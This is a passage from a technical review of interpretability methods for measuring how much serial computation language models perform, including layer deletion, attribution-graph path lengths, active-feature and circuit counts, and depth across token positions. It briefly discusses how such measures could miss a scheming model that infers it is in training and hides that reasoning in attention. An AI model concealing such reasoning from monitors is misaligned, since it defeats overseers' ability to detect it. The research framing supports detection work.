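Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote during normal operation. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of neighboring layers was about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer may therefore do little harm partly because the next layer would have removed some of its output anyway. This can't be the only reason, since GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern but tolerates deletions well.

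### Vectors the network has never seen

Deleting a layer gives the next one an input unlike those it received in training, so the resulting damage may have little to do with the computation the deleted layer performed. Sun and colleagues found that replacing the middle layers of Llama-2-7B with copies of the center layer did much more harm than skipping them, evidently because a wrong contribution disrupts the network more than a missing one.

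Healing can partly separate the two kinds of damage. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers of Llama-2-70B except the last. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU quickly fell almost to the level of guessing. With healing, the model did nearly as well as when they had chosen the layers by similarity. They take this as strong evidence that fine-tuning repairs the join between layers and doesn't teach the model anything new. If they are right, removing layers without healing greatly overestimates how many layers the model needs to answer the questions.

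Healing also changes what the experiment measures. A healed network has different weights and may have learned another way to produce the behavior. Its success shows that a shallower network can do the task, which is evidence about the depth needed. But the original network may still have used the removed layers.

### Redundant layers

Deleting layers one at a time misses any computation that two layers duplicate, and Lad and colleagues suspect that such duplication is common. They suggest that the residual stream lets a network behave like an ensemble of shallower networks that all contribute to the output, so losing one contribution rarely changes the result.

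The obvious remedy is to delete several layers at once, but a 32-layer network has more than four billion subsets of layers, so researchers can test only a small fraction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) narrows the search by first removing the parts known to produce a behavior and then looking for others that become important as a result. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searches for a separate combination of layers for each input and lets layers run more than once. For most models, harder math problems were more likely to need a changed sequence of layers, and accuracy rose with the total number of layers run.

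Any working combination of layers found this way gives an upper limit on the number the behavior needs, because a smaller combination may also work. A search over many combinations can produce a right answer by chance, particularly when there are few possible answers, so the combination should also work on similar questions not used in the search.

### Rare deep computations

A model might use most of its depth only occasionally, and an average over ordinary text would then hardly show it. Csordás and colleagues partly guard against this by taking maximums, but a maximum only covers the prompts in the sample. If a deep computation occurs on 1% of prompts, a sample of 20 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

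Curth and colleagues think that earlier studies missed adaptive use of depth because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. Their family stories always have a one-token answer and a known number of relationships. Besides using the logit lens, they changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at a single position and layer. If this brings back the original answer, the restored vector carries the information the model needs at that point. Because the vector comes from a real story, restoring it disturbs the network less than inserting an average vector would.

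In most pretrained models, information about the changed word began to spread to later tokens at an earlier layer when the story was longer. In the pretrained models, the information also began to reach the answer's position at an earlier layer in longer stories, but only when the original relationships were all between siblings. In models that Curth and colleagues had trained on the task, the information began to spread at an earlier layer and the models finished combining it at a later one, so longer stories took up more layers. The tests used at most 30 stories for each model and length.

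## Path length in attribution graphs

Path length is the number of steps in a chain of causes leading from a network's input to its output. It is closer to serial depth than any measure based on deleting whole layers. Counting the steps requires a map of what depends on what, and an attribution graph is one such map for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the possible outputs and the active features, which are directions in activation space that each tend to represent one recognizable thing. Its edges estimate how strongly one node directly influences another.

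### Short paths in residual networks

Before transformers existed, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) counted paths through image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. Each module in these classifiers adds its output to a running vector, as transformer layers do. A signal can go through a module or around it, so a network with $n$ modules has $2^n$ paths from input to output. The number of modules on a path follows the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ fair coin tosses. With 54 modules, the average path goes through 27, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35.

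"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" sampled paths of each length and measured the gradient that reached the input along them, to find out which paths matter for training. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as paths got longer. When the number of paths of each length is taken into account, almost all the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of the total. The paper also describes training a new network with a random 23 of its 54 modules active at each step, so that a typical path had 11 or 12 modules. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, which is not a significant difference.

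This is evidence about which paths carry the training signal, but a trained network may use other paths to classify a particular picture. Dividing an output among paths is also mathematically difficult because the modules are nonlinear. A module's response to the sum of two signals is not the sum of its responses to each, so the contributions of separate paths don't add up to the output. Attribution graphs deal with this by replacing or freezing the nonlinear parts of the network.

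### How researchers build the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the procedure used at Anthropic. It has five steps.

1. Replace the MLPs. Single neurons in an MLP often respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to imitate the MLP, producing the same output from the same input, but does so through a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at once. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs.
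2. Freeze attention and normalization. Attention patterns determine how much each position takes from every other position, and normalization divides the residual stream by a number that depends on its size. The researchers record both for the prompt and treat them as constants. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear.
3. Add error nodes. The transcoders' imitation is imperfect, so at each layer and position the researchers add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the imitation. The result matches the original model's output exactly on this prompt. An error node has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains it.
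4. Calculate the edges. The weight of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the effect of one unit of that activation on the target. If a feature for Texas has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.5, the edge has a weight of 2. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.
5. Prune the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what is left.

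To calculate influence, they take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges so that those entering each node add up to 1. The influence of a path is the product of its edges. If the matrix $A$ holds the rescaled edges, then $A^i$ gives the influence of all paths with exactly $i$ edges, and the total influence is $A+A^2+A^3+\dots$

Anthropic's transcoders differ from the earlier kind in one respect that matters a great deal for path length. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. With $a^k$ for the feature activations at layer $k$, the imitation of the MLP at layer $\ell$ is

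$$\hat y^{\,\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^k .$$

### Three lengths for one graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After they grouped similar features, the graph had one route from Dallas through Texas to a feature for saying "Austin", and another from the word "capital" through a feature for saying the name of a capital. They concluded that the two-step reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin coexists with a shortcut that doesn't depend on working out the state.

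A six-node version is enough to show how different definitions of length work. The weights below are invented, and the shortcut is a single edge from Dallas to the output.

| From | To | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | Texas | 1 |
| Token "capital" | Say a capital | 1 |
| Texas | Say "Austin" | 0.5 |
| Say a capital | Say "Austin" | 0.5 |
| Say "Austin" | Output "Austin" | 0.8 |
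| Token "Dallas" | Output "Austin" | 0.2 |

Three paths lead from the input to the output. The shortcut has one step and an influence of 0.2. The path through Texas has three steps and an influence of 1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and so does the path that starts from "capital".

The shortest path length is the smallest number of edges on any path from an input token to the output, which here is 1. The longest path length is the largest such number, which is 3. The influence-weighted mean counts each path $p$ in proportion to its influence $I(p)$:

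$$\bar\ell=\frac{\sum_p I(p)\,\text{length}(p)}{\sum_p I(p)}=\frac{0.2\times1+0.4\times3+0.4\times3}{1}=2.6 .$$

The shortest and longest lengths ignore the strength of each route. If the shortcut's weight rose to 0.9 and the weight of the other edge into the output fell to 0.1, these lengths would still be 1 and 3, although the model would now rely mostly on the shortcut. The mean would fall from 2.6 to 1.2, but it can be misleading too, since no path in the graph has 2.6 steps. Dallas affects the output by two routes, with a third of its influence taking one step and two thirds taking three, so the number of steps from Dallas to Austin is better described by a distribution than by a single number.

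Ameisen and colleagues report this distribution cumulatively, as the influence $P_\ell$ of all paths of at most $\ell$ steps from input tokens. In the example, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are both 0.2, and $P_3$ is 1. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a path that makes "Austin" less likely counts as much as an equally strong path that makes it more likely.

Experiments on the real model support the claim that it reaches the answer through Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". These tests show that the intermediate step affects the answer, but not how much of the answer depends on it.

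The size of the shortcut may depend on the model's training data. Yang, Kassner and colleagues point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that the first item in a question and the answer may have appeared together in a training document, so they built a test set that leaves out questions where this might have happened. Dallas and Austin must appear together in many documents. A question about an obscure Texas village has the same logical structure but gives less opportunity for a shortcut, so its mean path could well be longer.

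### The same model with two path lengths

The choice of transcoder can change the path length even when the model and prompt stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones. Both sets had 10 million features and were trained on the same 18-layer language model. The paper also includes a pair of graphs for one analogy about capitals.

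Much of the difference comes from repeated features. When the model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length 7 consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder represented all of them with features in layer 1. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so a piece of information fades relative to the rest unless later layers strengthen it. On this view, the long path mostly preserves information about Copenhagen rather than adding steps of reasoning, so the shorter length is the better estimate of how much reasoning the model did.

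But merging features can also remove real steps. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other in later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the interaction also happens in the underlying model, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

The training penalty that keeps the number of active features low also encourages merging several features into one. For each feature, the penalty grows with the feature's activation multiplied by the length of its concatenated output vectors. Suppose a computation needs to write a vector of length 1 into each of four layers. A single feature that writes to all four has a concatenated vector of length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, while four separate features with the same activation have a total length of 4.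 The penalty therefore tends to favor one early feature, even if the network computes the four outputs in stages.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small network with hand-set weights, so its algorithm is known. The network takes four true-or-false inputs. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of the first two is true and whether exactly one of the last two is true, and its second layer checks whether both conditions hold. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output using only features in the first layer, so the two-step computation appeared to take one step. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write directly to later layers' outputs, recovered both steps.

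Grouping the features by meaning after building a per-layer graph would make seven Copenhagen features count as one. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand for their diagrams because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough, so the resulting length would depend on the person doing the grouping. Grouping can also create loops. If Copenhagen features activate Denmark features, which activate later Copenhagen features, the grouped graph has an edge in each direction and no longest path.

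The problem is worse for comparisons between models, which speed-prior arguments require. Two models with different learned goals would each need transcoders that imitate them well, and a difference of one step in mean path length could come from the transcoders. The means of 2.3 and 3.7 for a single model already differ by more than one step.

### Graphs of correct and incorrect reasoning

If the structure of these graphs reflects how a model computes, it might differ between correct and incorrect reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using per-layer transcoders. The model wrote out solutions to true-or-false logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. For each step of a solution, the researchers built and pruned a graph, reduced it to a list of measurements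 and trained a classifier on these measurements to predict whether the step was wrong.

The table gives the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen wrong step received a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50. The last column shows the best of ten other methods, which used the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Task | Classifier using graphs | Best other method |
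|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| Word problems | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but little of it seems to come from path length. The measurements fall into three groups: overall statistics, such as the number of nodes and the model's confidence; the influence and activation of individual nodes; and the shape of the graph, including its shortest and average path lengths. Removing the shape measurements lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing the node measurements lowered it to 88.3. The groups probably overlap, so path length may be more informative on its own than this suggests, but Zhao and colleagues don't report a score for it alone.

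The signs of error also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on word problems, and one trained on logic scored 44.4, worse than guessing. If long paths were a general sign of either careful or confused reasoning, the classifiers should have transferred better between tasks. Zhao and colleagues had expected that if the shortest path from the input to the output was long, the model was ignoring the question. Under a speed-prior argument, the same long path would be a sign of extra computation.

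The researchers built each graph at the last token of a finished step, so it may partly reflect how the model processes an error it has already written. Graphs built just before the step scored 86.0 on arithmetic, lower than the original graphs but well above the other methods.

In one case, the model multiplied by 7 too early when evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). Setting a single multiplication feature in the last layer to zero made the model do the addition first and get the right answer. The mistake came from that feature being active at the wrong time, which a measure of path length would not identify.

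Applying the method to long chains of thought takes a lot of compute because each graph covers only one prediction. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) reduce this by selecting a few informative tokens in each sentence and allowing only features at those tokens as sources. They use the smaller graphs to check whether written reasoning matches the internal computation. The restriction may do little harm for that purpose, but it would distort path length because it removes any path through an unselected token.

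### Choosing where to look

An attribution graph shows what information attention moved but not why attention moved it, and for some behaviors the missing part is most of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly with "B". The graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", which was active on the correct answer, but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The path is short because the model chose among the options when it computed the attention pattern, which the method treats as given.

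Path length in an attribution graph is the number of MLP features along the path, and attention does not count as a step. The weight of an edge sums over every linear route between two features, including routes through several attention layers in a row, so information can move from one position to another and then to a third within a single edge.

Path length could also miss hidden reasoning. If a scheming model inferred that it was in training and used that conclusion only to decide which parts of the text to attend to, the features involved might have no path to the output in the graph. Its path length could then match that of a model that had not made that inference.

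### Broken paths and pruning thresholds

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so they cut paths short. Suppose the transcoder in the Dallas example had no feature for Texas. The contribution of Texas would then appear as an error node, and the only remaining path from Dallas would be the one-step shortcut. The model would appear not to reason about the state at all. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the model's refusal back to the request.

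Error nodes remove more influence from long paths than from short ones, because they can interrupt a long path at more steps. If error nodes supplied a fifth of the influence on every node, a two-step path would keep 64% (0.8²) of its influence and a seven-step path only 21%. The influence-weighted mean is therefore biased toward short paths. In a pair of example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output came from input tokens with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37% with per-layer ones. The rest came from error nodes. The per-layer average of 3.7 may therefore be a larger underestimate than the cross-layer average.

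Long paths are also the least certain to exist in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later and diverged substantially in later layers.

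Pruning can change the measured path length even when the underlying graph stays the same. The procedure scores each edge by multiplying its weight by its target's influence on the output. In the Dallas example, the edge from "say Austin" to the output scores 0.8, the shortcut scores 0.2, and each of the other four edges scores 0.4, for a total of 2.6. A threshold of 98% of this total keeps every edge. A threshold of 90% drops the shortcut, because the other five edges account for 92%. The shortest path then grows from one step to three, and the mean rises from 2.6 to 3.

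Ameisen and colleagues describe their pruning thresholds as arbitrary, chosen to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read. They compared path lengths in unpruned graphs, so the comparison doesn't depend on those thresholds. This works for the influence-weighted mean, which weak paths barely affect, but not for the shortest and longest paths. In an unpruned graph, almost any prompt will have some token with a weak direct edge to the output and some weak chain of features that runs through most of the layers.

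## Counting active features, neurons and circuit parts

Researchers count a network's active parts to measure how much it does at each step. The length of a path in an attribution graph doesn't measure this, because a three-step path can involve one feature per step or five hundred. A count for one layer measures width, and a count for the whole network measures total work. Neither count measures depth. For example, the knockout tournament and the search through the list take the same total work but differ in depth.

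### Active features per token

One way to count features uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector from inside the model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at one token, the number of active features is

$$L_0=\sum_i \mathbf 1[a_i\neq 0].$$

Researchers usually report the average over many tokens. Transcoders, which imitate MLPs in attribution graphs, have an $L_0$ too.

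Researchers largely choose the value of this measure. They train some autoencoders with a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, added to the squared reconstruction error. Suppose three features at right angles to one another would reduce the error by 9, 4 and 1. For the same language model, all three are worth using at $\lambda=0.5$, only two at $\lambda=2$, and only one at $\lambda=5$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the autoencoder whose $L_0$ was closest to 100 at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the 100 is an experimental setting rather than a finding about Gemma.

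The count also depends on the size of the dictionary. A larger dictionary might have a single feature for "princess" where a smaller one combines "royal" and "woman", which lowers the count from two to one. A dictionary with a separate feature for every training example would have an $L_0$ of 1. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders of different sizes on one small language model. The number of features that ever became active grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

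Active features also differ in how much computation they use. The model in that experiment has four layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A feature in a per-layer transcoder has 1,536 weights, 768 for reading and 768 for writing. A cross-layer feature in the first layer has 3,840 because it can write to all four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compare methods by the number of weights in their active parts.

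The count can still be informative within a single model and dictionary. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for lines of code written by a Gemma model. The average number of active features differed by about half a standard deviation between correct and incorrect lines. If the counts in each group followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct line and a randomly chosen incorrect line would differ in the same direction as the averages about 64% of the time.

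$L_0$ counts active features even when they have no effect on the output. This is an advantage for testing speed-prior arguments, because $L_0$ could rise when a scheming model does extra reasoning that leaves its answer unchanged. However, it would rise just as much for features that serve no purpose.

### Neurons above a threshold

Counting neurons avoids the need for a dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give each MLP neuron $v$ an attribution $A_v(x)$ on prompt $x$. This is the neuron's activation multiplied by the estimated effect of one unit of activation on the output. As in attribution graphs, they freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts to calculate the effect. The count is then

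$$N_\tau(x)=\big|\{v: A_v(x)\ge \tau\,m(x)\}\big|,$$

where $m(x)$ is the sum of the scores of the five likeliest next tokens and $\tau$ is 0.005. A neuron therefore counts if it supplies at least 0.5% of the total.

When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. These groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the Texas group made Llama name the capitals of other states.

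The threshold undercounts computations spread across many neurons. If 1,000 neurons each supplied 0.1% of the total, the count would be zero even though together they supplied all of it. The formula also leaves out neurons that lower the scores, however strongly they do so. Counting groups instead of neurons doesn't help much, because the researchers choose the number of groups by hand. They still do so in *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping by comparing the input tokens that drive each neuron and the outputs it affects.

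### The smallest circuit that keeps a behavior

A more direct test disables everything outside a chosen set of parts and checks whether the behavior survives. Let $m(C)$ be the model's performance when only the parts in circuit $C$ work normally, $m(M)$ the performance of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the performance with every part disabled. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

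and the size of the smallest circuit that keeps a share $\alpha$ of the performance is

$$k(\alpha)=\min\{|C| : F(C)\ge\alpha\}.$$

Suppose the full model favors the right verb form by 6 points, the fully disabled model by 1 point, and a circuit by 5.5 points. The circuit's faithfulness is (5.5 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 90%.

Arora and colleagues applied this test to sentences such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". Keeping the roughly 200 neurons with the highest attributions was enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. The count depends heavily on the unit. When they counted the numbers in the MLPs' output vectors instead of the neurons that produce those vectors, circuits had to be about 100 times larger. When they counted connections between neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness.

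Ranking parts by attribution doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. ACDC, an earlier method from Conmy and colleagues (2023), removes connections between large parts, such as attention heads, one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. The circuit that remains can depend on the order in which connections are removed. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever at least one of five neurons is active, and the behavior to preserve is answering "yes" to six prompts.

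| Neuron | Prompts on which it is active |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

The smallest circuit is A and B. If a search deletes A first, the network still answers every prompt, because C, D and E cover the first three prompts. The search can then delete B for the same reason. It stops with C, D and E, since deleting any of them would leave two prompts unanswered. A search that deletes C first ends with A and B.

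This is an instance of set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together include every item. Set cover is NP-hard, and making one neuron for each set turns any set-cover problem into a network of this kind. A method that always found the smallest circuit efficiently would therefore also solve set cover efficiently. So finding the smallest working part of an existing network is hard, as the earlier results showed for finding the smallest network that computes a function.

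Counting is also harder in real networks because parts can cancel each other out. If one neuron raises a score by 3 points and another lowers it by 3, removing either one changes the output, but removing both does not. A search that tests one part at a time therefore keeps both. Gemma-2-2B has 239,616 MLP neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so testing every pair would take about 29 billion experiments.

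### Measuring circuit size in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made small circuits easier to find by training transformers whose weights are mostly zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained the models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

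They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, single numbers in the attention calculation, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect these nodes.

The search uses gradients instead of testing nodes one by one. Every node has a trainable number that determines whether it stays in the circuit, and training minimizes

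$$\text{task loss}+\lambda\times\text{number of nodes kept}.$$

Switching a node on or off is a sudden jump that gives no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The researchers then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. The trained masks also produced much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, which suggests that attribution-based counts can be far too high. Even the mask-based counts are not minimal, since the researchers could often remove a few more nodes by hand.

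The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit is small enough that a researcher can read the order of the steps from its diagram. The simplified circuit for counting nested brackets has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out 59 other neurons and attention channels.

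A small circuit in a sparse model, like the success of a healed network, is evidence about the computation a task needs, not about what the dense model uses. The 16-fold difference therefore doesn't show that dense models do 16 times as much work. Circuit size is also a poor guide to how much compute a model takes to run. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics processors handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently.

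### Counting the weights an input needs

Parameter decomposition counts pieces of the model's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each component measures how far its input points in the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $u_c$. A trained function gives every component an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. The method then multiplies the component by

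$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1,$$

and requires the output to stay about the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. A component with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength. One with an importance of 0 can have any strength from none to full, whatever happens to the others. Training also penalizes importance, so a component should score above zero only if the input needs it.

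There are infinitely many choices of $r_c$, so the 2025 version tests random ones. The 2026 version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also searches for the choices that do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used 9,972 components overall and needed an average of 205 (2.1%) per token. The averages for layers one to four were 45, 19, 50 and 92.

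These 205 components don't account for all of the model's performance. When the researchers kept only the components with importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. In a separate set of runs, however, the number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 even though the number available varied by a factor of eight.

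Requiring the output to hold under every combination rules out a trivial decomposition, in which each training example has its own component that produces the right output on that example and is marked as unimportant on all others. Every input would then need exactly one component, but the decomposition would not help explain how the model works. It fails this requirement because switching on components made for other examples would spoil the output.

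The same requirement greatly changes the size of circuits. For predicting the closing bracket in "< u , v >", an ordinary mask search found a circuit of 14 components, which failed completely when the researchers switched other components partly back on in the most damaging way. A search that guarded against such damage kept 162 components for a closely related prediction, the same bracket directly after "u". Circuits from the ordinary search also often performed better than the whole model, which suggests that they don't reproduce what the model does. Complete robustness would be too strict a standard, though, because a search for the most damaging combination can add up small amounts of noise from unused components until the answer changes.

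### How few units can force an answer

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WASD*, look for the smallest set of units in Gemma-2-2B that can preserve an output when the prompt changes. They fix the activations of a few units, alter the prompt, and measure how often the model still gives the original output. They add units in order of attribution, keep each one that helps, and stop when the output is preserved at least 90% of the time. Then they try removing each unit. On a task about whether a text is positive or negative, an average of 1.5 units preserved the output 92% of the time.

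Yu and colleagues fix each unit at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation, which may be enough to override a computation that normally involves hundreds of other units. The result is therefore better evidence of how easily someone can control the output than of how much computation produces it, and it doesn't show that judging a text takes only one or two units.

### Superposition

Neuron counts are hard to interpret partly because one neuron can help represent several features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns, each spread across several neurons. This works as long as few features are active at once. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 separate circuits into layers of 21 neurons, with one circuit active at a time.

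Neuron counts can't be summed across circuits that share neurons. If each of the 64 circuits used three neurons, the counts would total 192, although the layer has only 21 neurons. A feature spread over five neurons also counts five times as much as a feature with its own neuron, even if both carry the same information. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that a single weight can also take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

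Superposition can also make a part active when it isn't being used, because the part can respond to patterns that merely resemble its own. Parts often respond without affecting the output for other reasons too. One attention component in the 67-million-parameter model responds strongly to most forms of "to be", but it usually affects the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. A count of active components would include it for both "she is" and "there is", while a count based on importance would usually include it only for "there is".

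### Zero, mean and borrowed activations

Researchers disable a part by replacing its activation, and their choice of replacement affects which parts a circuit seems to need. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 5. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes and the neuron appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the 5, which may disrupt later layers and make the neuron appear necessary. The results reverse for a neuron that is inactive during the task but averages 2 on other text. Zero ablation changes nothing, while mean ablation using the average from the other text adds a signal that may disrupt later layers.

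The string-closing circuit contains a real example, an attention signal that is nearly constant. Setting it to zero increased the model's loss more than five times as much as setting it to a constant value. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation throughout. They found that borrowing activations from a paired prompt made it much easier to get good scores but gave less complete circuits. In one task, for example, the model has to track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so borrowing activations misses the part of the circuit that copies the name.

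Comparisons may still hold under a different method even when the counts change. When Arora and colleagues repeated their tests with zero ablation, MLP neurons still gave smaller circuits than the other units they tried.

### Length of description and work on one input

A circuit for a whole task includes every part needed for any of the task's prompts, but the network may use only a few of those parts on a single prompt. Three hypothetical networks, each with 40 neurons, show the difference.

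| Mechanism | Neurons in the circuit | Active on one input | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 40 stored answers | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Forty checks side by side | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Calculation with 40 steps in a row | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Circuit size is the same for the table, the parallel checks and the long calculation. The number of neurons active on one input distinguishes the table from the other two, but doesn't distinguish those two from each other.

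The size of a circuit for a whole task corresponds most closely to the program length $|p|$ in Levin's cost, $|p|+\log_2 t$, and the work done on one input corresponds to the running time $t$. The two can change independently. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights of a sparse model are nonzero takes roughly $L_0\log N$ bits, where $L_0$ is now the number of nonzero weights and $N$ is the total number of weights. Doubling $N$ with $L_0$ fixed adds about one bit per nonzero weight, because each could be in twice as many places, but adds no multiplications by nonzero weights.

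Using circuit size to test for a speed prior could therefore give the wrong answer. A lookup table for a million questions would have an enormous circuit, yet Hubinger expects a strong enough penalty on time to favor this kind of solution.

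## Computation spread across token positions

The small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed used an average of 205 weight components per token. Using a per-token count to measure a behavior assumes that the model does the computation at the token where the behavior appears. But a model that ends a line of verse with "rabbit" may have selected the word several tokens earlier. Counting components at "rabbit" would miss most of that computation, which would instead be wrongly attributed to the earlier word.

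### A grid of layers and positions

An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position. It compares the position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, then adds up the values, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. The model stores the keys and values, so later positions can use earlier results without recomputing them.

If $h_l(i)$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after $l$ layers, then

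$$h_{l+1}(i)=F_{l+1}\big(h_l(1),\dots,h_l(i)\big),$$

where $F_{l+1}$ is the next layer. Everything on the right comes from one layer down, so information can reach a later position only by also moving up a layer. A path through an $L$-layer network therefore has $L$ layers, however many positions it visits. Extra input positions add width but no serial depth.

A token that the model writes does add depth, because it depends on the last layer's output and is fed back into the first layer. After $k$ written tokens, the longest path can run through $(k+1)L$ layers.

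The grids below show a three-layer network with four positions. Each entry is the largest number of layers that can have run one after another by that point. In the first grid, all four tokens belong to the prompt.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second, the model writes the tokens at positions 3 and 4.

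| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
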